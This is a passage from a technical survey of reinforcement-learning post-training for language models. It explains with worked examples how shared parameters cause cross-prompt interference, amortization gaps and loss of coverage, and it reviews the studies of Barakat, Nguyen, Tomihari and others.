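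Two methods with the same parameters and the same per-prompt optima can still reach very different compromises, depending on what they average over prompts. Cohen and colleagues average exp(r/β), while the best shared policy in the two-prompt example comes from averaging the reward itself. With weights of 3:1, their rule would give response 1 a probability of 0.690 instead of 0.731. The value 0.690 is the ordinary average of the separate optima, 0.75 × 0.881 + 0.25 × 0.119, and supervised fine-tuning on samples from those optima would also give it. At β = 0.04, their rule gives 0.75, while averaging the reward gives 0.999996.

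### Whether a large enough network closes the gap

These policies may be artificially weak. A modern language model has billions of parameters and can distinguish between prompts, so perhaps it can represent every tilted optimum at once.

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, work out when a shared function can close the amortization gap. If fitting each input x_n separately gives optimal parameters ν_n, a shared function f closes the gap if f(x_n) = ν_n for every n. Such a function exists only if identical inputs never need different parameters, and the network must also be flexible enough to represent it. They prove that the function exists when each observation depends only on its own latent variable and on parameters shared across the dataset. It does not exist in general for hidden Markov models, where each latent variable also depends on the previous one.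 To close the gap for these models, the network would need the entire dataset as input.

A function that maps each prompt to its tilted optimum exists, because π*(·|x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. A shared function can also be surprisingly small. In one of Margossian and Blei's examples, a function with three parameters matches separate fits to 10,000 observations. For 10,000 clothing images, a network with 64 units in each hidden layer was enough. So the objection is plausible as a claim about what one network can represent, at least for a finite set of training prompts.

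Training still has to find the right weights. In another experiment, Margossian and Blei found that some shared networks failed to converge within 20,000 steps, depending on their random starting point. Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, which reduced the amortization gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats but did not close it. In a language model, an update for one prompt also changes the probabilities for others, so training may stop before they are optimal for every prompt.

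Margossian and Blei suggest fitting the inputs separately for a few steps after shared training converges, to see whether the results improve. For a language model, one could copy the trained network and continue training the copy on a single prompt. If J_x rises, the shared network had not reached that prompt's optimum. Attributing the rise to sharing would still require a per-prompt control.

There is some direct evidence that language models can learn to sample from a chosen posterior. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with an objective from generative flow networks, which are policies trained to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. The loss compares the model's log-probabilities with the ratios the target requires, and it can reach zero for all sequences at once if the model has enough capacity.

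In their simplest test, Hu and colleagues asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers had a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform target, which fell to 0.0000975 after training with their method. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the model learned to give valid numbers, but their distribution remained heavily skewed. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure because their target was uniform. But if all valid numbers earn equal reward, the tilted posterior also keeps the model's original odds between them, so the skew alone is not a departure from that posterior.

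That test used one prompt, so it involved no sharing between prompts. Hu and colleagues also trained a model to sample reasoning steps for about 1,000 arithmetic problems with three or four numbers. On new problems, its accuracy was 95.2% with three numbers, 75.4% with four and 40.7% with five, a length absent from training. Supervised fine-tuning reached 72.1%, 19.6% and 12.8%. A shared sampler can evidently carry over to new inputs, though less well to harder and less familiar ones. These accuracies do not measure the distance from the posterior, so the size of the amortization gap is unknown. Each model was also trained on only one kind of task, and Hu and colleagues left a single sampler for many tasks to future work.

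More capacity can make the approximation worse on untrained prompts. Cremer and colleagues found that their larger encoder overfitted and produced poorer posteriors for new images than a smaller encoder with a more flexible distribution. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) similarly reports that too little capacity widens the gap on training data, while too much harms generalization. Margossian and Blei leave accuracy on new data as an open question.

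The two-prompt example shows why closing the gap on trained prompts leaves this question open. Suppose a number u describes each prompt, with u = 1 for prompt 1 and u = −1 for prompt 2, and the logit for response 1 is w × u. Setting w = 2 gives both tilted optima exactly, so the gap is zero. An untrained prompt with u = 0.5 then gets a logit of 1, which raises the probability of response 1 from 0.5 to 0.731. If the logit is w × u³ instead, w = 2 still gives both optima, but the probability at the untrained prompt rises only to 0.562. Both policies score the same on the training objective, which includes no reward from the untrained prompt.

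## How an update on one prompt moves another

The policies w × u and w × u³ in the two-prompt example scored the same in training but behaved differently on a third prompt, because the same change in w affected that prompt more under one policy than the other. In a language model with billions of weights, how much an update on one prompt affects another also depends on how strongly the probabilities at the other prompt respond to the weights the update changes.

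### One gradient step

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes as that weight increases. Suppose the model answers another prompt x' with y' and receives reward r. A basic policy-gradient step changes the weights by

Δθ = η r ∇ log π(y'|x')

where η is a small learning rate. Since log π(y|x) depends on the same weights, it changes too. To first order, the change is the inner product of its own gradient with Δθ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

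Δ log π(y|x) ≈ ⟨∇ log π(y|x), Δθ⟩ = η r K((x,y),(x',y'))

K((x,y),(x',y')) = ⟨∇ log π(y|x), ∇ log π(y'|x')⟩

K is the tangent kernel. Rewarding y' at x' makes y more likely at x if K is positive, makes it less likely if K is negative, and has no first-order effect there if K is zero.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the kernel between two responses is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each response. Answers to unrelated questions can therefore have a sizable kernel just because they share an opening phrase or a format.

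### Adding up the prompts

Training averages such steps over many responses and prompts. With N equally frequent prompts and no KL penalty, the gradient of the objective is

∇J = (1/N) Σ_x' Σ_y' π(y'|x') r(x',y') ∇ log π(y'|x')

In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, the weights move at the rate ∇J. Taking the inner product with ∇ log π(y|x) gives

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) Σ_x' Σ_y' π(y'|x') r(x',y') K((x,y),(x',y'))

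The probabilities at x' always add up to 1, so the gradients ∇ log π(y'|x') average to zero over the model's own responses. The kernel then averages to zero over y' as well, and the average of reward times kernel equals their covariance:

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) Σ_x' Cov_y' [ r(x',y'), K((x,y),(x',y')) ]

with y' drawn from π(·|x'). A prompt x' pushes y up at x if the responses that earn more than average at x' tend to have a positive kernel with y.

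Li and colleagues credit this identity to two earlier analyses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how training on one example affects the model's output on another, for supervised and preference training. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extended their analysis to reinforcement learning.

The term with x' = x is the own-prompt term, and the others are cross-prompt terms. If each prompt has its own parameters, each log-probability depends only on the parameters for its own prompt. The gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y'|x') then have no nonzero entries in common when x' ≠ x, so their inner product is zero and the cross-prompt terms vanish. With a free score for each response, the remaining term gives the drift toward likelier responses that was derived earlier, (1/N)(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

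With a KL penalty, the effective reward r − β log(π/π_ref) replaces r. It is constant across responses at a prompt's tilted optimum, so its covariance with the kernel is zero there. If a network reaches the tilted optimum at every training prompt, every prompt's term in the update is therefore zero. But training can also stop where the terms are nonzero and cancel. In the earlier example with one shared logit, the two prompts' terms for response 1 are equal and opposite, so the policy stays at 0.5 even though neither prompt is at its optimum.

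An untrained prompt has no own-prompt term and no penalty of its own, so only cross-prompt terms can move it.

### Two prompts and both kernel signs

In a simple example, two prompts are equally frequent, and each has one correct and one wrong answer. The model answers prompt 1 correctly 90% of the time and prompt 2 correctly 50% of the time. Training changes the logit of the correct answer at each prompt by ⟨θ, φ⟩, where φ is a fixed unit vector for that prompt. The overlap c is the inner product of the two unit vectors.

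The gradient of the correct answer's log-probability is (1 − s)φ, where s is the probability of that answer. The kernel of prompt 1's correct answer with itself is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and its kernel with prompt 2's correct answer is 0.1 × 0.5 × c = 0.05c. Only correct answers earn a reward, so the own-prompt term is ½ × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0045 and the cross-prompt term is ½ × 0.5 × 0.05c = 0.0125c.

| Overlap c | Own-prompt term | Cross-prompt term | Rate of change of log π(correct answer) at prompt 1 |
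|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0045 | 0.00625 | 0.01075 |
| 0 | 0.0045 | 0 | 0.0045 |
| −0.5 | 0.0045 | −0.00625 | −0.00175 |

With a negative overlap, the correct answer to prompt 1 becomes less likely, even though that answer is rewarded. Prompt 1 is nearly solved, so its own update is small, and a moderate update from prompt 2 outweighs it.

The drop in accuracy on prompt 1 is temporary here. If training continues, accuracy on prompt 1 falls to about 89% by the time accuracy on prompt 2 reaches 73%. The push from prompt 2 then weakens, and accuracy on both prompts approaches 100%. The same weights can fit both prompts because the two directions are not exactly opposite, so a longer run removes interference that would be visible if training stopped early.

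Negative kernels also occur in real networks. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on multiplication and measured the kernel between pairs of prompts for the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning began, 13% of these kernel values were negative.

### The baseline and rejected responses

Subtracting the same number from every reward at a prompt leaves the covariance unchanged. Training programs subtract such a baseline, usually the average reward at the prompt, to make updates from a limited number of samples less noisy. With a verifier and a pass rate V, subtracting the average gives an accepted response a reward of 1 − V and a rejected one a reward of −V.

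A rejected response thus produces a negative update, and shared parameters carry that update to other prompts. To see how strong the push is, suppose that the kernel links only identical responses, with strength κ between prompts x and x'. Prompt x' then changes the logit of a response h at x at the rate

(κ/N) π(h|x') [r(x',h) − V(x')]

If the model never produces h at x', this is zero whether or not the verifier would have accepted h there. The relative weight of acceptances and rejections also shifts during training. At a pass rate of 0.3, an acceptance counts as +0.7 and a rejection as −0.3, while at a pass rate of 0.9 they count as +0.1 and −0.9. Li and colleagues point out that a wrong answer the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on others can therefore spread early in training and decline later.

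The average update lowers the probability of rejected responses by the same amount with or without a baseline. Without one, a response with reward 0 causes no update of its own, but each update that makes accepted responses more likely takes probability away from rejected ones.

This push can change the odds between equally rewarded responses. In the worked example with three responses, B and C have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, the verifier accepts both, and the pass rate is 0.3. We add a second prompt where the model answers B half the time and an unrelated response D the other half, and we set κ to 0.5 between the prompts and 1 within each.

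- With separate parameters, the log-odds of B to C at the first prompt grow at a rate of 0.035.
- With shared parameters and a second prompt that accepts D and rejects B, they fall at a rate of 0.0275.
- If the second prompt accepts B and rejects D, they grow at a rate of 0.0975.

At the tilted optimum, the odds would stay at 2 to 1 in all three cases. The verifier's decisions at the first prompt never changed, so the differences between the cases come entirely from the second prompt. (A negative κ would swap the last two results.)

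### Fine-tuning on given responses

Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one update as a product of three factors. For a model that predicts a single token,

Δ log π(·|x) ≈ −η A(x) K_z(x,x') G(x',y')

G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits at x'. In supervised fine-tuning, G is the model's current distribution minus a vector with a 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere, so −G points from the current prediction to the target. K_z, the tangent kernel of the logits, converts −G at x' into a change in the logits at x. A(x) subtracts a weighted average from that change so that the probabilities at x still add up to 1. The kernel K defined above applies the same centering to K_z at both prompts.

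The training method mainly affects G. A policy-gradient step multiplies the supervised G by the reward minus the baseline, so a reward below the baseline reverses the update's effect, both at x' and at any other prompt it reaches through K_z.

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate this with a small image classifier. Training it on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but has little effect on images of a 0.

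They then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets of human or AI preferences. For 500 of the training questions, they tracked the log-probability of many possible responses, including good answers to other questions. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely as responses to the wrong question, while answers to test questions became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Both kinds are fluent answers to a different question, so the continued rise probably comes from training on the answer under its own prompt, which is a cross-prompt effect.

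Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. Their evidence is about log-probabilities, though, and a response can become much more likely but still be too unlikely to appear.

Negative updates also spread to other responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In these experiments, rephrased versions of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrased versions of the preferred ones, although none of the rephrasings were in the training data. This comparison is between responses to the same prompt, but in the formula a negative update on one prompt affects responses to other prompts in the same way.

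When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely response, and many others lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland call this squeezing. During eight passes through the data with DPO, the log-probability of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63, while nearly all the other responses they tracked became less likely. Squeezing should be weaker in reinforcement learning because it usually penalizes responses the model has just produced, which tend to be more likely than responses from a fixed dataset.

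Calculating the kernel for whole responses takes a lot of compute. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the three-factor form to measure the influence of one prompt on another, but only for the first token of the response.

### Reinforcement learning and similar features

Tomihari's version for reinforcement learning adds up the contributions of all training prompts, sampled responses and token positions, and includes the KL penalty in the reward. A language model computes a list of numbers, called the feature vector, from the text so far, and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits. Tomihari divides the logit kernel into a representation part, which comes from training the output matrix, and a gradient part, which comes from training all the parameters before it.

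The representation part is the inner product of the two feature vectors, and it applies equally to every token. If it is positive, rewarding a token in one context raises that token's logit in the other, however different the two texts are. If the features were identical everywhere, training the output matrix would amount to learning the single bias vector that Cohen and colleagues added at every step.

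Different prompts often have similar feature vectors. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of 500 prompts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest similarity for any pair was 0.25 for Pythia and 0.04 for Qwen.

Tomihari argues from this that reinforcement learning makes models more confident, because rewarding what the model already tends to say reinforces it in all contexts. The argument covers only positive rewards. When training subtracts a baseline from the reward, penalized and rewarded responses get about equal weight, and a token equally common in both gets no net push from this part of the kernel. Tokens more common in rewarded responses still gain in all contexts.

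Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on general instructions, using rewards from a separate model. The first-token distribution became steadily more concentrated over six passes through the data, and the responses became less diverse. These results fit the argument but don't show that parameter sharing was the cause. The drift toward likelier responses within each prompt would have a similar effect, and so could the tilted optimum itself. The experiment had no per-prompt control to separate these explanations.

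Another experiment by Tomihari tested the representation part more specifically by first training only the output matrix, which leaves the gradient part at zero. The reward barely improved, and the largest changes were mostly to tokens for document structure, such as the end-of-text marker and "Supplementary", much as with the bias vector of Cohen and colleagues. When Tomihari then trained all the weights, the reward rose sharply, so most of what this model learned seems to have required changes to the features.

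### Finite steps, Adam and a changing kernel

The identity is exact for gradient flow but only approximate for the finite steps of real training. In the two-prompt example with an overlap of −0.5, a single step with η = 1 changes the log-probability of the correct answer at prompt 1 by −0.00176, close to the predicted −0.00175. With η = 100, the predicted change is −0.175 and the actual change is −0.389. The error in one step shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and learning rates in language model training are typically very small.

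Adam causes a more serious problem. Its steps depend on gradients from earlier batches, so an update is no longer the sum of separate contributions from each prompt. Tomihari's theory assumes plain gradient ascent, but the experiments use Adam. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) also omits momentum and Adam from its theory.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) derives a replacement kernel for the early stage of training, when Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. The kernel is ⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x'))⟩, where f is the model's output. It isn't symmetric, so x' can affect x more than x affects x'. The paper also cites a finding that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. Li and colleagues note that Adam handles each weight separately, so prompts with separate parameters still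 cannot influence each other.

The kernel also changes as the weights change, which limits how well a kernel measured before training can predict the outcome. The identity still holds because it uses the kernel at each moment. If the kernel stayed fixed, fine-tuning would be equivalent to training a linearized model, in which the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights.

Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language classification tasks, using a 125-million-parameter model and 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 tasks, predictions from the initial kernel were about as accurate as fine-tuning, and 8 tasks consistently passed all the tests for a fixed kernel. On movie-review sentiment with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% and the kernel 89.2%. On sorting questions by type with 16 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%.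 The approximation worked best when the prompt turned the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank problem, which the pretrained model could already partly solve. The tests were lenient, since a linearized model passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that penalizing movement of the weights can keep a model closer to its linearized version. The table gives some of the paper's results for the same base model on two tasks. The KL divergence compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its linearized version.

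| Penalty strength | Grammar: KL divergence | Grammar: accuracy | Sentiment: KL divergence | Sentiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 80.2% | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.320 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brought the two models closer but reduced accuracy, and a weak one didn't always help. In reinforcement learning, the usual KL penalty restricts the model's outputs on the training prompts, not its weights, so it may not have the same effect.

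These experiments used supervised training on small classification tasks, where the model has far less to learn than in a long reinforcement learning run. Ren and Sutherland concede that a fixed kernel may be too strong an assumption even for ordinary fine-tuning of language models. Ren's thesis makes the weaker assumption that the kernel's size may change but the ranking of which examples influence each other most stays roughly the same. In a digit classifier, the kernel's size changed considerably during training, while the ranking between digits stayed fairly stable. A stable ranking would be enough to predict which prompts an update affects most, but not how far their probabilities will move by the end of training.

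## When trained prompts work against each other

An update that raises the pass rate V on one training prompt can lower it on another. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, define prompt interference by the inner product of two pass-rate gradients:

κ(x,x') = ⟨∇V(x), ∇V(x')⟩

A small step of size η along ∇V(x') changes V(x) by about ηκ(x,x'), so interference has the same sign as κ. Since V adds up the probabilities of accepted responses, κ is a weighted sum of tangent kernels between accepted responses to the two prompts. Both κ and these kernels are zero when each prompt has its own parameters.

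### Earlier work on learning several tasks

Researchers had observed this conflict in networks that learn several tasks at once. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) measure it by the cosine similarity of two gradients. Their smallest example has two contexts and two actions, with a different action correct in each context. The policy has one parameter for each context plus a bias shared by both. Raising the bias makes the same action more likely in both contexts, which improves performance in one and worsens it in the other. The cosine similarity between the two contexts' gradients is −1/2 for all parameter values.

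Under gradient flow on the sum of the two pass rates,

dV₁/dt = 2V₁²(1 − V₁)² − V₁(1 − V₁)V₂(1 − V₂)

and the equation for V₂ is the same with the indices swapped. If V₁ is 0.1 and V₂ is 0.5, V₂ rises at a rate of 0.1025 while V₁ falls at 0.0063. Schaul and colleagues call this situation winner-take-all. When V₂ gets close to 1, its gradient fades and V₁ can recover, but only slowly, because the policy now rarely tries the correct action in context 1. Total performance stays nearly flat for a long time.

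The plateau depends on both conditions. Supervised training of the same policy has the same cosine but no plateau, because it doesn't require the policy to find the correct action by itself. Using a separate network for each context also removes the plateau. Even with a shared bias, both pass rates usually approach 1 eventually, as in the earlier example with an overlap of −0.5.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, try to remove the conflict during training. When the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two tasks have a negative cosine, their method subtracts from each the part that opposes the other:

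g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

They point out that conflict alone is not harmful, because the average gradient still leads toward better average performance. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply. A finite step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict. On a difficult set of robot tasks, the method raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

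Gradient surgery does not necessarily reduce the amortization gap. In the earlier example with one shared logit and prompt frequencies of 3:1, the two gradients point in opposite directions at the start, so the projection sets both to zero and the policy stays identical to the reference model. The gap stays at 0.217, while ordinary gradient ascent reduces it to 0.157.

### How pass@k training can lower pass@1

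Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt, it equals 1 − (1 − V)^k. Developers who can check several attempts sometimes train for pass@k directly. Barakat and colleagues study why training for pass@k can reduce pass@1, the single-attempt accuracy.

The two objectives never disagree on a single prompt. By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k is

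k(1 − V)^(k−1) ∇V

which is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a weight w = k(1 − V)^(k−1) that is never negative. A KL penalty doesn't create a disagreement either. The optimum for one prompt is still the reference model tilted toward accepted responses, with exp(w/β) as the factor for an accepted response, where w takes its value at the optimum.

Averaging over prompts is what allows a conflict, because w is large for hard prompts and tiny for easy ones. Write P₁ and P_k for the average pass@1 and pass@k, and define the agreement of a prompt as a(x) = ⟨∇V(x), ∇P₁⟩. A prompt has negative agreement if improving it lowers the average pass rate. Barakat and colleagues show that

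⟨∇P_k, ∇P₁⟩ = w̄ ‖∇P₁‖² + Cov(w, a)

where w̄ is the average weight. A small step toward higher pass@k therefore lowers pass@1 exactly when the covariance is below −w̄‖∇P₁‖². The prompts that get the most weight must be the ones whose improvement hurts the rest. If no pair of prompts interferes negatively, this is impossible for any k.

Suppose a model trains on three equally frequent prompts. It solves prompts 1 and 2 with probability 0.6 and prompt 3 with probability 0.1. Their pass-rate gradients are (0.2, 0.1), (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0), so prompt 3 interferes negatively with both others. The average gradient ∇P₁ is (0.1, 0), and the prompts' agreements with it are 0.02, 0.02 and −0.01.

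| k | Weight of prompts 1 and 2 | Weight of prompt 3 | w̄‖∇P₁‖² | Covariance | ⟨∇P_k, ∇P₁⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.0113 | −0.0067 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.256 | 2.916 | 0.0114 | −0.0177 | −0.0063 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 3.826 | 0.0128 | −0.0254 | −0.0126 |

Training for pass@2 still improves pass@1. At k = 4, a small step raises the pass rate of prompt 3 but lowers each of the other two by twice as much.

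Hard prompts may be especially likely to interfere with others. In a toy model by Barakat and colleagues, an easy and a hard prompt look almost the same to the policy but have different correct answers. The hard prompt is hard because the policy answers it like the easy one, and correcting that answer makes the policy worse on the easy prompt. One large training step on the pass@10 objective raised pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowered pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

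### Results on mathematics and code

Barakat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They computed gradients for the final hidden layer, using only the easy and hard problems from a set of 2,000 MATH problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these were 464 problems with a pass rate above 0.85 and 86 with a pass rate below 0.10. Agreement was mostly positive for easy problems and mostly negative for hard ones. The average agreement was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights.

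This test is more likely to find a conflict because it leaves out every problem of medium difficulty. The gradient estimates for hard problems are also noisy. The reported weights imply that the model solved 38 of the 86 hard problems only once in 32 attempts each, so each of those gradients depends on a single correct response.

A training run gives better evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 on 2,000 problems and tested it on 500 others. The table gives averages over five runs, and the cosine is between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients.

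| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.032 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.066 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.154 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.133 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.246 |

The fall in pass@1 is small but well outside sampling error (95% interval: 1.9 to 2.9 points). Barakat and colleagues caution that their condition describes one moment in training. Weights and agreements both change as the model learns, so pass@1 might recover later.

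On code, κ was negative for 5.6% of problem pairs with a small coding model on the HumanEval benchmark, and for 23.3% with Llama-3.1-8B on 60 problems from another benchmark, MBPP. Some of these negative values may be artifacts. The most negative HumanEval pair consists of two problems that the model solved in every attempt. At a pass rate of 1 the true gradient is zero, so the measured value for this pair is probably mostly sampling noise.

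### Falling coverage in ordinary training

Most developers train for pass@1. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. They trained three models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, without a KL penalty.

To measure interference, they drew four answers to each training problem from the base model and tracked how training updates changed the log-probability of the correct ones. An average decrease counts as negative interference. They also averaged the squared change over all the answers to see how strongly an update affects problems outside its batch.

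The squared change grew during training, and the average change for correct answers trended downward. Pass@1 rose steadily, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model pass@256, averaged over four test benchmarks, fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling. Results for two of the benchmarks, before and after training, are:

| Model | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
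|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.8% → 72.7% | 95.6% → 95.0% | 16.8% → 24.0% | 70.7% → 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.7% → 80.4% | 96.0% → 92.8% | 11.6% → 29.4% | 66.9% → 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.6% → 54.1% | 91.4% → 88.2% | 8.3% → 15.8% | 49.3% → 50.7% |

Coverage fell in most of these cases but not in all.

No tilted optimum would show this pattern. A correct response has the highest possible reward, so for every positive β, tilting makes it at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Tilting therefore never lowers the pass rate or pass@k. When the base model's correct answers to training problems become less probable, the trained model is departing from the optimum. On the test problems, falling coverage contradicts the hypothesis that the model moves toward the optimum for the would-be reward.

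This measure of interference differs from κ, though, because particular correct answers can become rarer while the pass rate rises, if other correct answers gain more probability than these lose. Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that when the log-probability of correct test answers dropped, pass@128 tended to drop too. But coverage tends to fall whenever correct answers become less probable, whatever the reason, so the correlation is only weak evidence about the cause.

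A better clue comes from how the Qwen models solve problems, sometimes by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and training made the models use it almost everywhere, even on Minerva, where code had been more accurate at first. Rewards for Minerva problems would not have favored that change.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most probable answer was wrong, and replaced the usual KL penalty with one that makes the model keep imitating base-model answers. Pass@256 on Minerva rose to 68.8% for the smaller Qwen model and 71.7% for the larger one. Measured interference also fell, but they made both changes at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of problems alone.

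### One problem at a time

When many problems share a batch, it is hard to tell which of them caused a change. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one problem at a time, again without a KL penalty. After training on three problems in sequence, the model solved the first in 11 of 16 attempts. The second and third belonged to a family of problems about the volume of a prism, and the model solved four variants from that family in all 64 attempts.

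Cui and colleagues then returned to the first problem.

| Step of retraining | First problem | Prism family | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 64/64 | 78.1% |
| 25 | 10/16 | 22/64 | 74.0% |
| 125 | 16/16 | 24/64 | 71.9% |
| 200 | 16/16 | 23/64 | 75.0% |

The model relearned the first problem and lost most of its performance on the family. Nearly all of that loss came in the first 25 steps, before performance on the first problem had improved at all. If the two solutions simply competed, one would expect performance on the family to fall as performance on the first problem rose.

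Earlier in the sequence, training on one problem also had both positive and negative effects on others. During the first 50 steps on the second problem, success on the third rose from 2/16 to 11/16, while success on the first fell from 16/16 to 10/16. Success on the second problem itself rose only from 5/16 to 6/16.

Training on a single problem can be unstable even on that problem. Cui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the second problem and saw its success rate there fall from 10/16 to 0/16 during training. The loss in the prism family comes from one run on one model, and a general disturbance of the weights could explain it as well as a specific conflict between problems.

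### Different wordings of the same task

Even prompts that ask for the same thing produce somewhat different gradients. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared gradients for different wordings of the same examples in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The gradients for two wordings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. On 57% of the trained parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs.

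The second figure, for sign conflicts, is about what one would expect from gradients that mostly agree. If gradient entries were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, at least two of four wordings would disagree in sign on 60% of parameters, and at least two of five on 67%. Even the lowest cosine between two wordings averaged about 0.29, which is positive interference by an inner-product definition.

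Disagreement was greatest in the early layers, which depend most on the exact wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore argue that each batch should contain only one wording. This had only a slight effect on average test scores. Compared with putting all wordings of an example in one batch, scores were higher for two models and slightly lower for the other two.

### Could sharpening within each prompt explain it?

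Coverage might also fall without any conflict between prompts. Even a policy with separate parameters for each prompt drifts toward its more likely responses, and this sharpening may be enough to reduce coverage.

If trained prompts don't affect each other, each exact gradient step on a reward of 0 or 1 raises V at every one of them. Pass@k rises with V, so it can't fall. With sampling noise, pass@k can fall even when no prompt affects any other. Suppose V is 0.1 at every prompt, so that pass@256 is almost 100%. If noisy training takes 30% of the prompts to V = 1 and the rest to V = 0, pass@1 triples to 30% while pass@256 drops to 30%.

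The reward that Nguyen and colleagues used can also make a correct answer less likely. A wrong answer scored −0.5 if it was in the required format and −1 otherwise. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, a well-formatted wrong answer with probability 0.8, and a badly formatted wrong answer with probability 0.19. Even if each response has its own independently adjustable score, the exact gradient at first lowers the correct answer's probability, because the well-formatted wrong answer gains so much probability. Nguyen and colleagues also demonstrate sharpening in a simulation with a single prompt, where the likelier of two rewarded actions came to dominate.

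Their main experiment therefore doesn't distinguish interference from sharpening, although sharpening on separate parameters could hardly have produced all of the results. At 64 problems per step, 500 steps cover 32,000 problems, less than one pass through the training set. If each problem had its own copy of the model, each training problem's copy would have had about one update, and the copies for the test benchmarks would have had none. Training must therefore have affected the test problems through shared weights. The effect could have been a general tendency to give the most typical kind of answer, learned from many prompts that all pushed in the same direction. Coverage would then fall through positive transfer of sharpening, even if success on one problem didn't reduce success on another.

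When Barakat and colleagues trained a model on pass@8, pass@8 rose and pass@1 fell. This is harder to explain by sharpening, which should raise pass@1 and lower pass@8. If each problem had separate parameters, exact pass@8 training would also have raised pass@1 on every training problem that was neither impossible nor already solved, and would not have affected the test problems. The result therefore suggests interference, but the run used a different objective from ordinary training and doesn't explain the loss of coverage there.

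The retraining experiment by Cui and colleagues rules out sharpening within the prism problems, because none of them was in the training batch. The gradients Sadrieh and Štefánik measured don't bear on the objection, since they involve neither rewards nor coverage. Only Schaul and colleagues directly compared shared parameters with separate ones, and they used toy problems with a few contexts.

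## A controlled comparison of shared and separate parameters

Li and colleagues compared shared and separate parameters in a small transformer. The prompts were the 64 multiplication problems with both factors between 2 and 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The task was small enough that they could compute the exact probability of every answer to every prompt, so they could not mistake sampling noise for a departure from the tilted optimum.

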